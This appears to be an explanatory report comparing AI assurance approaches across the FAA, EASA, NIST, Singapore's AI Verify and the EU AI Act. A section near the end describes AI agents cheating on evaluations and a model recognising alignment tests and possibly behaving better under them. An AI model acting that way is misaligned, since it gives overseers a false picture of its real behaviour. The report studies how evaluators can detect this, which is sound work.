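Physical parts are easier to test than machine learning because nature is mostly continuous. A bracket that holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes will almost certainly hold eleven. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, Neogi (2024) told an FAA meeting that limited testing gives no such compelling evidence about how machine learning will behave under all conditions. For example, a network that finds the runway at noon and at dusk may still miss it at four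 in the afternoon, when a long shadow crosses the threshold.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by putting a simpler system in charge of safety. A conventional monitor could compare the network's runway position with satellite navigation and switch the guidance off if they disagree, which is safe only if the pilot can land without it. The developer would rely on the monitor for the most demanding safety claim. The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the primary system. One answer is that the backup may be safe but much less useful.

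### EASA's learning assurance

To get evidence about how a model learned, EASA proposed in 2021 shifting the assurance process to focus on the data and "on the learning and its verification" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). The resulting method, *learning assurance*, is a set of planned activities meant to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The finished model must also meet its performance requirements and handle conditions that were absent from its training.

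EASA's concept paper on machine learning includes a use case on visual landing guidance, which the agency developed with Daedalean. In such a system, a network estimates where the runway lies in a camera image. The details below are illustrative.

The developer sets the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the network should work, such as daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, paved runways and a certain range of approach angles. This partly replaces the missing traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to EASA's latest proposals. An engineer who cannot show which rule produced an output can at least show that the network was operating within the declared conditions when it produced it.

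**Managing the data.** The developer sets requirements for the accuracy, completeness and labelling of the photographs, then checks the photographs against them. Twenty kinds of runway, ten kinds of weather, ten lighting conditions and ten approach paths make 20,000 combinations, so even a million photographs might include no wet concrete runway at sunset. The developer also keeps separate sets for training, for adjusting the model and for the final test, because a network can do well on photographs used to develop it without having learned to find runways in new ones.

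**Training.** The developer records the data, settings and software behind each version so that an investigator can reconstruct how a faulty model came about. EASA's guidance up to 2024 concentrated on models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change in flight. If the developer wants credit for the training process itself, EASA also expects proof that the training tools are reliable.

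**Verifying generalisation and robustness.** *Generalisation* is how well the network performs on new images from its operational design domain. EASA wants a quantified bound on how far performance could fall, supported by tests on independent data. *Robustness* is how well the network performs despite disturbances such as camera noise, dirt on the lens or unusual weather.

**Moving the model to the aircraft.** Engineers often train a network on powerful computers and then shrink it to run on a small onboard computer. They have to show that the smaller network performs no worse. EASA draws the whole process as a W, with one V for the learning and another for conventional implementation and testing.

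The system records data in service so that the developer can monitor it for declining performance and investigators can study accidents. If an airport installs runway lights unlike any in the training photographs, the developer may discover the problem from these records.

EASA also requires suitable explanations of the model's behaviour for engineers and for the people who use it.

Verification is the most difficult step. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that an EU research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), had examined practical methods for measuring generalisation, robustness, and the completeness and representativeness of data. Engineers can measure all of these to some extent, but only relative to conditions they have thought of. If a network makes no serious error on 100,000 independent test images, its error rate on similar images is below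 about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. But successive frames from one landing are nearly identical, so 100,000 frames might amount to only a few hundred independent tests. The test also provides no evidence about images outside the range the testers sampled.

Completeness has the same weakness. A developer can count how many of the 20,000 combinations the photographs cover, but can't tell from that count whether a condition such as snow is missing from the list. For robustness, mathematical proofs can sometimes show that no small change to an image will move the estimated position of the runway by more than a set amount. Neogi notes that such methods often fail to scale to large systems. The proofs also don't cover larger changes, such as a long shadow or a flock of birds.

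EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. According to mefby's summary of the latest concept paper, it aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty". Under the policy that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, EASA would not at first accept machine learning in items at levels A or B, and a developer could not avoid this limit by arguing that the network was only a small part of a larger system. Learning assurance has therefore not yet solved the three-billion-hour problem, and EASA did not offer it as a solution for the most critical equipment.

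### The FAA's preference for examining the finished model

The FAA began with individual projects and planned to write general guidance later. One early case was a tool from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Its compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Because the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation would do little harm, the tool received level D. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom (Cofer) works for Collins, present the project as proof that existing processes can handle machine learning.

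The altitude tool was also a favourable case because its network imitates a known algorithm, so engineers can run the original on any input and compare the answers. The landing system has no such reference. Engineers can survey the runway's position, but they have no complete formula for what a runway looks like through a dirty lens in evening light. Success with the altitude tool is therefore only weak evidence that the same approach would work for computer vision.

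The FAA worries that the international standard now in preparation, ED-324/ARP6983, pays too much attention to how developers build a model and too little to the model they deliver. It wants requirements and evidence on six characteristics of the model:

- its precision, meaning how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data
- its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain
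- its expected error when it makes predictions
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how fully the data cover the valid inputs

This demand is sensible because passengers depend on the finished model, and a developer could keep perfect records while training a bad network. Neogi likewise argues that a rigorous process probably leads to better models but cannot serve as the only evidence. But direct measurement of the model is limited by what testing can show, and these limits are most severe at levels A and B. Regulators need both kinds of evidence, and even both may not be enough for the most critical systems.

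The FAA is also studying a more general scheme called the Overarching Properties. A developer would argue that the system's specification captures what people want (*intent*), that the system meets its specification (*correctness*) and that anything else it does has no unacceptable effects (*innocuity*). The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Tests can show that the landing system finds runways, but it is much harder to show that it will never identify a motorway as a runway.

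Both agencies want to start with less critical systems. The first version of the international standard will cover only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A and B. In August 2025 the draft was going through ballots and consultation, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing the standard. Publication was due in mid-2026.

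The FAA gives even lower priority to systems that keep learning in flight. It distinguishes *learned AI*, which stays fixed in service, from *learning AI*, which changes. A developer can test each new version of a learned system before releasing it, but a learning system could change during a flight, so the developer would have to justify the learning process itself.

### Whether ethics belongs in a safety approval

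The two agencies disagree about which harms an approval should cover. The FAA leaves ethics out of its roadmap because Congress gave it authority to promote safe flight, which does not extend to the wider social effects of AI. A system that monitors pilots' health must still work for all pilots, because a missed heart problem could endanger an aircraft.

EASA also wants an ethics-based assessment, partly for the sake of public confidence. The agency groups fairness and non-discrimination with "societal acceptance", and considers them especially important where AI influences safety decisions or uses sensitive personal data. In an EASA survey of aviation professionals, about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the AI scenarios presented, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. Their worries included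 the limits of AI performance, privacy, liability and security. The survey supports EASA's view that acceptance is a problem, but it is weaker evidence that a fairness assessment is needed, since several of these worries concern safety or the law.

EASA's other reason is that the EU's AI Act requires aviation rules to take account of its provisions on high-risk systems, which protect people's rights as well as their safety. But EASA's interest in ethics is older than the Act and goes back to the expert group's 2019 guidelines.

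The difference could matter for the pilot-health monitor. Suppose the device detects illness equally well in every ethnic group but gives healthy pilots from one group twice as many false alarms. The false alarms would ground these pilots and damage their careers, but flights would be no less safe if healthy replacements flew instead. An ethics assessment should catch this problem, but the FAA's safety review might miss it, even though the agency says the monitor must work "without unfair advantages". EASA's assessment should also consider what happens to the pilots' medical data.

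The FAA's narrower scope has an advantage because its engineers have a developed scale for the severity of failures, while neither agency has an equivalent scale for unfairness. A safety inspector may be a poor judge of how many false alarms are fair. But if nobody checks for unfairness before approval, pilots have to complain after the device has affected them, and they may not know that others have the same problem. This matters little for most equipment, since a runway detector, for example, makes no decisions about people, but it matters much more for systems that monitor or select crew.

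The agencies also differ in how they describe AI. EASA calls one of its levels of automation "human-AI teaming", while the FAA insists that AI cannot be a copilot and avoids mentioning trust in AI. The FAA fears that describing AI in human terms will obscure the fact that responsibility belongs to the people who design and maintain the system, and will lead pilots to expect a machine to fail in the ways a person would. EASA has not answered the question of who remains responsible when a system acts with little or no human involvement, but it advises other authorities to ask it.

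### Rules still in preparation

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. They contain general specifications for assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to AI that assists people or works with them. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September.

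A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the date, but the proposal had not appeared by September. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that may need changes, from aircraft design to ground handling.

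The third issue of EASA's concept paper, from June 2026, is not binding, but it covers more than the proposed rules. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge; and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

The same draft proposes changing how EASA judges acceptable risk. Certification has traditionally focused on what happens when equipment fails, and given no credit for accidents the equipment prevents. Under the proposed "net safety benefit", mefby explains, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. The idea is reasonable, since refusing a useful warning system can also lead to deaths. But the developer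 would have to prove the benefit, and serious accidents are so rare that this could take many years of flying. Developers may instead use data on more frequent events, such as unstable landing approaches, but would then have to show that reducing these also reduces accidents.

American policy is harder to track. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA planned to produce two draft policy papers by the end of that year, one asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early and the other listing technical points to discuss. Papers on specific uses were to follow in early 2026. On September 28, 2026, the FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject. The agency may have finished the papers, dropped them or not yet drafted them.

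The roadmap also predicted that existing regulations would be adequate for learned AI, with new methods for showing compliance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. Where no general policy applies, an American developer has to agree with the FAA on what evidence will be enough for each project, as Collins did.

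## The United States and Singapore: measurement and testing

NIST is the US government's measurement laboratory. Unlike the FAA, it cannot keep a product off the market, and companies are free to ignore its guidance on AI. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecoms and media, but its AI Verify framework is also voluntary. Both bodies think assurance should rest on agreed methods of measurement, which will improve as people try them on real products, but neither decides what result is good enough.

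Starting this way makes sense because, in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The UK's concern about setting detailed rules too early therefore also applies to compulsory tests.

### Measuring within NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Under *govern*, which runs through the other three, the firm with the screening tool would decide who is responsible for the tool and which policies apply to it. Under *map*, the firm would work out who applies for its jobs, what the tool does to their applications and how it could harm them. Under *measure*, it would test the tool, and under *manage*, it would act on the results, perhaps by repairing or abandoning the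 tool.

The Measure function has four parts. The firm chooses methods and metrics, starting with the most significant risks it has mapped. It then evaluates the tool against NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, tracks risks over time, and checks whether its measurements were useful. NIST wants people other than the front-line developers to take part in the assessments.

Some properties have no good metric. Under NIST's *Measure* guidance, organisations should document any risk or characteristic that they will not or cannot measure. For example, a firm with no record of applicants' ethnicity should report that it could not compare ethnic groups. According to the framework, failure to measure a risk does not mean that the risk is high or low.

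This rule encourages honesty about gaps but doesn't require the firm to close them. The firm could document the gap and still launch the tool, because NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate. The rule also covers both what a firm "will not" measure and what it "cannot", so readers may need to ask whether the firm had no method or just didn't want to pay for one.

NIST warns in its framework that people can oversimplify or game metrics, and that risks in real use may differ from those in a laboratory.

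### The unfinished revision

In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST had published no revision by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still current. A NIST (2026) briefing in March listed the new version as forthcoming, and the framework's web page describes it as in progress.

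The instruction does not mention fairness or harmful bias, so the characteristic that covers them could stay in the framework. The most obvious target is the part of the govern function that asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that handles AI risks. Until NIST publishes the revision, a firm that refers to the framework in a contract should name the version.

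The vocabulary has changed faster. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so NIST's newest documents refer to "SI". Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*

### The ARIA pilot

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme (ARIA) is an attempt to measure what happens when people use an AI system. Earlier NIST evaluations concentrated on accuracy, bias or separate technical abilities, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. ARIA examines each application in three ways:

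- *Model testing* uses a fixed list of prompts to confirm that the application can do what its developer claims.
- *Red teaming* has people try to make the application break its rules.
- *Field testing* has people use the application for ordinary purposes. NIST expects this to reveal what content they actually see, and whom the application helps or harms.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications performed harmless tasks that stood in for serious risks. One task was to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner that had to respect allergies and other requirements represented risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. A travel planner represented the risk of AI confidently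 stating false information, and the instructions suggested getting it to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

Stand-ins such as television spoilers let NIST test whether applications break rules without exposing anyone to real danger. However, the pilot did not show that an application that withholds spoilers will also withhold a patient's medical history.

Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, and the red teamers and field testers also answered questionnaires. NIST combined these judgements into the Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The law firm Fenwick described a plan for ten dimensions, including the seven characteristics in the framework, but the example scores that NIST (2025) published cover only validity and reliability:

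| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, since they did different tasks, but it is useful to compare a single application's results across the kinds of test. The meal planner did much worse on the fixed prompts than in ordinary use, while the television guide did worse in ordinary use. A buyer who had seen only the model tests would therefore have underrated the meal planner and overrated the television guide. In all three examples the overall score equals the worst of the three results, which is a cautious way to combine them.

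Part of the difference arises because the field scores include users' opinions and the model tests do not. On the five questions that annotators answered for both kinds of test, the television guide's scores are closer, at 2.3 and 2.9, but the meal planner's still differ widely, at 6.3 and 2.8. The samples were small, with eight fixed prompts for meals and three for television, and NIST is still developing ways to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final score. The pilot is good evidence that the kind of test can change the result, though not strong evidence of which kind is usually right.

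The annotators also found some conversations hard to judge. Before NIST calibrated the answers, they were undecided in 111 of 741 judgments (15%) about whether an application had broken a rule. If experts sometimes can't tell whether a chatbot has spoiled a television series or ignored an allergy, they may find it harder to tell whether one has treated a job applicant unfairly.

Politics may also have limited what the public learned from ARIA. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia and found 139 new ways to make them fail. Political pressure reportedly kept the study from publication, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, but a 2025 research paper later described the exercise and its results.

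### Common tests and custom tests

In July 2025, NIST published an outline for a general standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It plans to expand the outline into a full draft and submit it to a standards organisation, which may change it further. In August 2026, the standard was still an outline on NIST's website. The industry-funded Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose systems. These systems are harder to test in advance because their developers don't know how customers will use them, for example to plan meals or to screen job applicants.

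Progress has been quicker on narrower subjects. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and grades its answers. It explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST recommends these tests particularly when time, expertise or money is short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective.

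A companion report, introduced in NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, covers the statistics. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, it scores 80%. If those questions are a random sample of the ones it could face, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 86%, so a rival's score of 82% would give a buyer little reason to pay much more.

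An average score can also hide how consistent a system is. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks, might score 80% because it always completes the same four tasks out of five. It might instead complete every task four times out of five, which makes it hard to rely on for any of them. The Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to consider their research on agent reliability.

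In August 2026 NIST moved towards customised tests with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). An organisation starts with its own objectives and assembles "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. The firm with the screening tool might combine a check on past applications with a red-teaming exercise and a month in which recruiters review every rejection. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the framework with one-size-fits-all testing, and Marks's *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026) recommends it to managers who rely on checklists.

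Custom tests are more relevant to the user than common benchmarks, but their results are harder to compare. If two vendors each design their own assessment, a firm can't tell from the results which tool is better. NIST is working on both kinds of test, which seems right, but its drafts leave each organisation to decide how much weight to give each.

Anyone can inspect a public test, but developers can also train their models on its questions. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the ability to check AI is falling behind what AI can do, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation instead grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. One compromise would be to publish the method and keep the questions secret.

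The series has continued with a draft on "uplift", which usually means how much AI help improves a person's performance at a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened for comment on November 24. Evaluating uplift requires measuring how a person performs when working with a model, so a benchmark of the model alone is not enough.

### AI Verify

IMDA released AI Verify in 2022 and made its software open source the following year. A company runs the software on its own computers, so it doesn't have to hand its model or data to anyone. To test the screening tool, the firm would connect the model and a set of past applications with known outcomes. It would then run the technical tests, answer the process checks and generate a report for its managers or customers.

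Only three of the eleven goals have technical tests in the original toolkit:

| Goal | What the technical test examines |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Whether the model's errors or decisions differ between groups |
| Explainability | Which inputs most affect the model's output |
| Robustness | How well the model performs when someone alters the input data |

All eleven goals have process checks. Under accountability, for instance, the firm would state whether it has assigned responsibility for the tool and point to a document that proves it. Security has only process checks, so a report could show that the firm has a security policy even if no one has tested the tool by attacking it.

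This division depends on what software can compute. A program can compare the pass rates of women and men, but it cannot calculate whether managers oversee the tool properly. A process check is evidence about the organisation, and only indirectly about the system. The FAA made a similar complaint about the draft aviation standard. The firm also answers the questions itself, so AI Verify provides first-party evidence unless an outsider reviews the answers.

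AI Verify sets no pass mark because IMDA did not design it to define ethical standards. It lets companies demonstrate their claims about their systems, but IMDA does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias. A single threshold would also be hard to defend, because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. Without a pass mark, a company can truthfully advertise that it "tested with AI Verify" even after very poor results, so anyone who sees that claim should ask for the report.

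AI Verify's original technical tests suit models that classify or predict from tables or images. They would work on a screening tool that scores candidates' years of experience and qualifications, but not on one that writes an assessment of each candidate. IMDA therefore released Project Moonshot, a toolkit for benchmarking and red-teaming large language models, in 2024 and extended the AI Verify process checks to generative AI in 2025. In 2023, IMDA worked with NIST to map their frameworks onto each other, which lets a company reuse evidence from one in the other.

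### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the toolkit, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and published the lessons in May. The applications included a hospital's summaries of medical reports, a system for screening job candidates and tools for banks. The testers examined whole applications, which may add a company's documents, instructions and filters to a language model. A good benchmark score for the model alone is weak evidence that the hospital's summaries will include important findings such as a tumour.

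Choosing what to test was difficult because a general list of AI risks was too long and too vague. Each pair had to decide which failures mattered in its setting. The hospital, for example, cares much more about a missing diagnosis than about whether a summary sounds friendly.

Suitable test data rarely existed. Real records may be confidential and contain few unusual cases, while invented ones may be unrealistic. The participants had to create test cases using both people and AI, and someone who knew the field had to check them.

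Testers often couldn't tell from the final answer alone why an application had failed. If a system searches a firm's documents before it replies, a wrong answer could come from a bad search or from misreading the right document. Testing the intermediate steps helps the developer find the fault, but it requires access that a vendor may not want to give.

There were too many answers for human experts to read, so testers used language models as judges, and the pilot's report advised checking these judges against human opinion. Without that check, testers could overstate the error rate without knowing it. For example, if 20 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and the judge catches 90% of the wrong ones but also rejects 5% of the good ones, it will flag 18 bad summaries and 49 good ones. The apparent error rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

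The pilot shows that outside firms can test real applications in a few months. It is weaker evidence about the wider market, because all 17 deployers volunteered and cooperated. The pilot did not produce a common pass mark.

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing Global AI Assurance Sandbox in July 2025. The sandbox extended the work to AI agents and to risks such as data leaks and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model reads. A draft Starter Kit from May 2025 gave guidance on testing for four common risks: invented information, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The guidance fills part of the security gap in the original AI Verify, at least for language models.

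Other governments are working on the same methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers how to design, run and debug automated evaluations, including those that use a language model as the grader. The network's members include Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. They were still discussing how to evaluate agents when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

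### When a system behaves differently under test

Even an excellent test is useful only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. Its behaviour may change if the context does, as when a system tested on applicants for office jobs is then used on applicants for warehouse jobs. An assessor can address this by sampling warehouse applications and testing again.

Advanced models can spoil a test in ways that sampling does not fix, such as cheating. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents can use their tools to cheat on evaluations. For example, an agent asked to fix some software might find the official fix online and copy it, so its score would overstate its skill. The center built a tool to search transcripts of its past evaluations for such cases, and NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises other evaluators to review their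 transcripts.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend.

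Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, and that it suspects 96% of tests and no real tasks. In 1,000 tests, only 40 would go unsuspected, and the testers would see about two failures. In 1,000 real tasks, there would be about 50. Running 100,000 tests would not help, because the testers would only get a more precise estimate of the 0.2% failure rate in tests, when the rate in real tasks is 5%.

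The Institute's figure does not show that this happened. A model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. It might also suspect that real tasks are tests and be just as careful with them. But a good result is weaker evidence when testers cannot rule out that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. The problem is most serious for goals such as safety and security, where a model could have learned what testers want to see.

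Field testing is the most natural response to the problem of models recognising tests. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Evaluators can similarly study a model during real work, with no artificial test to recognise. But ARIA's field testers had set tasks, which a capable model might recognise as artificial. Field tests are also slow and may miss rare failures. Real users bear the harm if something goes wrong, so a developer could hardly use field tests to find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

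Evaluators can reduce the last problem by replaying real tasks in a closed environment, although the model may still detect differences. They can also read its transcripts for signs that it suspects a test, and compare its behaviour when those signs are present and absent. That comparison works only if the model writes its suspicions down, and the cases with such signs may also differ from the others in other ways.

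For many ordinary products, test recognition isn't a problem. A conventional screening model that scores a table of qualifications gives the same application the same score in a test and in use. If the tool relies on a language model that reads whole CVs, an assessor should use real applications where possible, since invented ones may look odd. After launch, the firm should keep comparing the tool's decisions with recruiters' judgements, including for a sample of rejected applicants, so that it can find out about good candidates the tool turned away.

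## The European Union: conformity with legal requirements

NIST and IMDA let companies decide whether to test an AI system. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bars a company from putting a high-risk system on the market until it has shown, by a prescribed procedure, that the system meets a list of legal requirements. Confidence in these systems is supposed to come from the law, because a company that sells one without meeting the requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

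The Act applies to vendors outside the EU that sell into it. Suppose the vendor of the screening tool wants to sell it to employers in France.

### Testing, certification and accreditation

The prescribed proof is a *conformity assessment*. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary standard for this work, defines it as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. In the version that NTIA quotes, the requirements may relate to "a product, process, system, person or body". The standard has separate terms for the activities involved:

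| Activity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic by a set procedure | A laboratory runs 10,000 past applications through the tool and records its error rate |
| Inspection | Examining something and judging whether it meets requirements | An expert judges whether recruiters can easily overrule the tool |
| Declaration | The maker's own statement that its product meets the requirements | The vendor signs a form |
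| Certification | An independent body's statement that something meets the requirements | A certifier confirms that the vendor's management procedures meet a standard |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent | UKAS recognises the certifier |

Accreditation applies to the people who do the checking, so a vendor that advertises an "accredited" AI product is misusing the word.

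### What the Act asks of the screening tool

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk, including education, policing and employment. The entry on employment covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a minor task, such as converting CVs to a common format. But this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to assess them. The screening tool profiles applicants, so it is high-risk.

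The vendor, whom the Act calls the *provider*, must then meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15:

| Article | Subject | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Find out how the tool could harm applicants, reduce the risks and judge whether what remains is acceptable |
| 10 | Data | Use data that represent the applicants well enough, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination |
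| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the tool's design, data, tests and limits before sale, and keep the description up to date |
| 12 | Records | Make the tool log events automatically so that people can trace problems |
| 13 | Information for users | Tell the employer how accurate the tool is, what its limits are and how to interpret its results |
| 14 | Human oversight | Enable a recruiter to understand, ignore or overrule the tool |
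| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each throughout the tool's life |

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reports, with named people accountable for them.

These requirements contain almost no numbers. Article 15 does not define an "appropriate" error rate for a hiring tool, and Article 10 does not set a threshold for deciding whether women may pass at 75% of the men's rate. An accountant would probably reject such wording as too vague to be a criterion. The requirements are binding, but the vendor has to work out what they mean for its own product.

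### Who checks the tool

The vendor also does the checking. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an annotated copy of the 2024 text, providers in seven of the eight areas must use *internal control*, a procedure that involves no outside body. Employment is one of the seven. Under Annex VI, the vendor carries out three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
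2. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool match the documentation.

The alternative, in Annex VII, is assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, and can obtain the vendor's training and testing data. If the vendor's tests are unsatisfactory, it can run its own. It then issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for systems in the eight areas, and carries out periodic audits. This assessment would provide much stronger evidence about the screening tool, but the Act does not require it.

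Once the vendor has judged that its tool complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the tool's compliance. It then adds the CE marking, in digital form for software, and registers the tool in an EU database. The CE marking here means only that the vendor has approved its own product, though an employer could easily mistake it for official approval.

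After the sale, the vendor must still collect data on how the tool performs and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If the tool keeps learning in use, changes that the vendor planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This is more permissive than the approach of the FAA, which has given low priority to systems that learn in flight.

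Of the eight areas, biometrics, such as face recognition, is the only one where the Act introduces outside bodies. A provider there may need a notified body, but it can choose internal control if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. Systems that help officials decide asylum claims or help police judge the reliability of evidence go through internal control, like the screening tool. AI in products such as medical devices counts as high-risk only if the product already needs an independent assessment, and the assessor then checks the AI requirements too.

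CDEI considered independent third parties essential for checking compliance with a standard, but no third party would check the screening tool. The best argument for internal control is that the vendor faces a large fine if its assessment is wrong. National authorities can demand its documentation and data, and in some cases its source code, which no British assessor can do without the client's consent. The threat of a fine works only if the authorities have the staff to investigate. The Commission may extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

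### A verdict before sale

The UK government lists conformity assessment as one of several assurance techniques, and it is narrower than assurance as a whole. The law fixes the requirements for a conformity assessment, whereas someone who commissions assurance can choose the question, such as whether the tool works for warehouse jobs. The result of a conformity assessment is yes or no, so a barely adequate tool carries the same CE marking as an excellent one. An assurance report might instead state that women pass at 75% of the men's rate and leave readers to judge. The vendor may not legally sell the tool without a positive conformity assessment.

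The assessment also takes place before sale, when the vendor has no evidence from French employers about how the tool treats their applicants. Monitoring after sale should fill this gap, but the vendor also does the monitoring. An employer that wants independent evidence about its own applicants would still have to commission it.

### Harmonised standards

Technical standards are meant to make the vague requirements precise. A *harmonised standard* is one that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may ignore the standards, but must then explain how else they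 met the requirements.

While harmonised standards are missing, a provider of face recognition must go to a notified body. But the screening tool's vendor uses internal control either way, so it may have to judge its own product without an official benchmark.

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). To save time, they decided to skip the final vote on any draft already approved in a public consultation and leave comments from the consultation for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. It is still a serious drawback, because a consultation is the main chance for outsiders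 to correct a draft before it has legal force.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management systems, on July 12, 2026. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards, on subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity, were still in development in October.

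EN 18286 gives the vendor a presumption that its procedures satisfy Article 17, but no presumption that its data are representative or its tool is accurate. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".

### The new timetable

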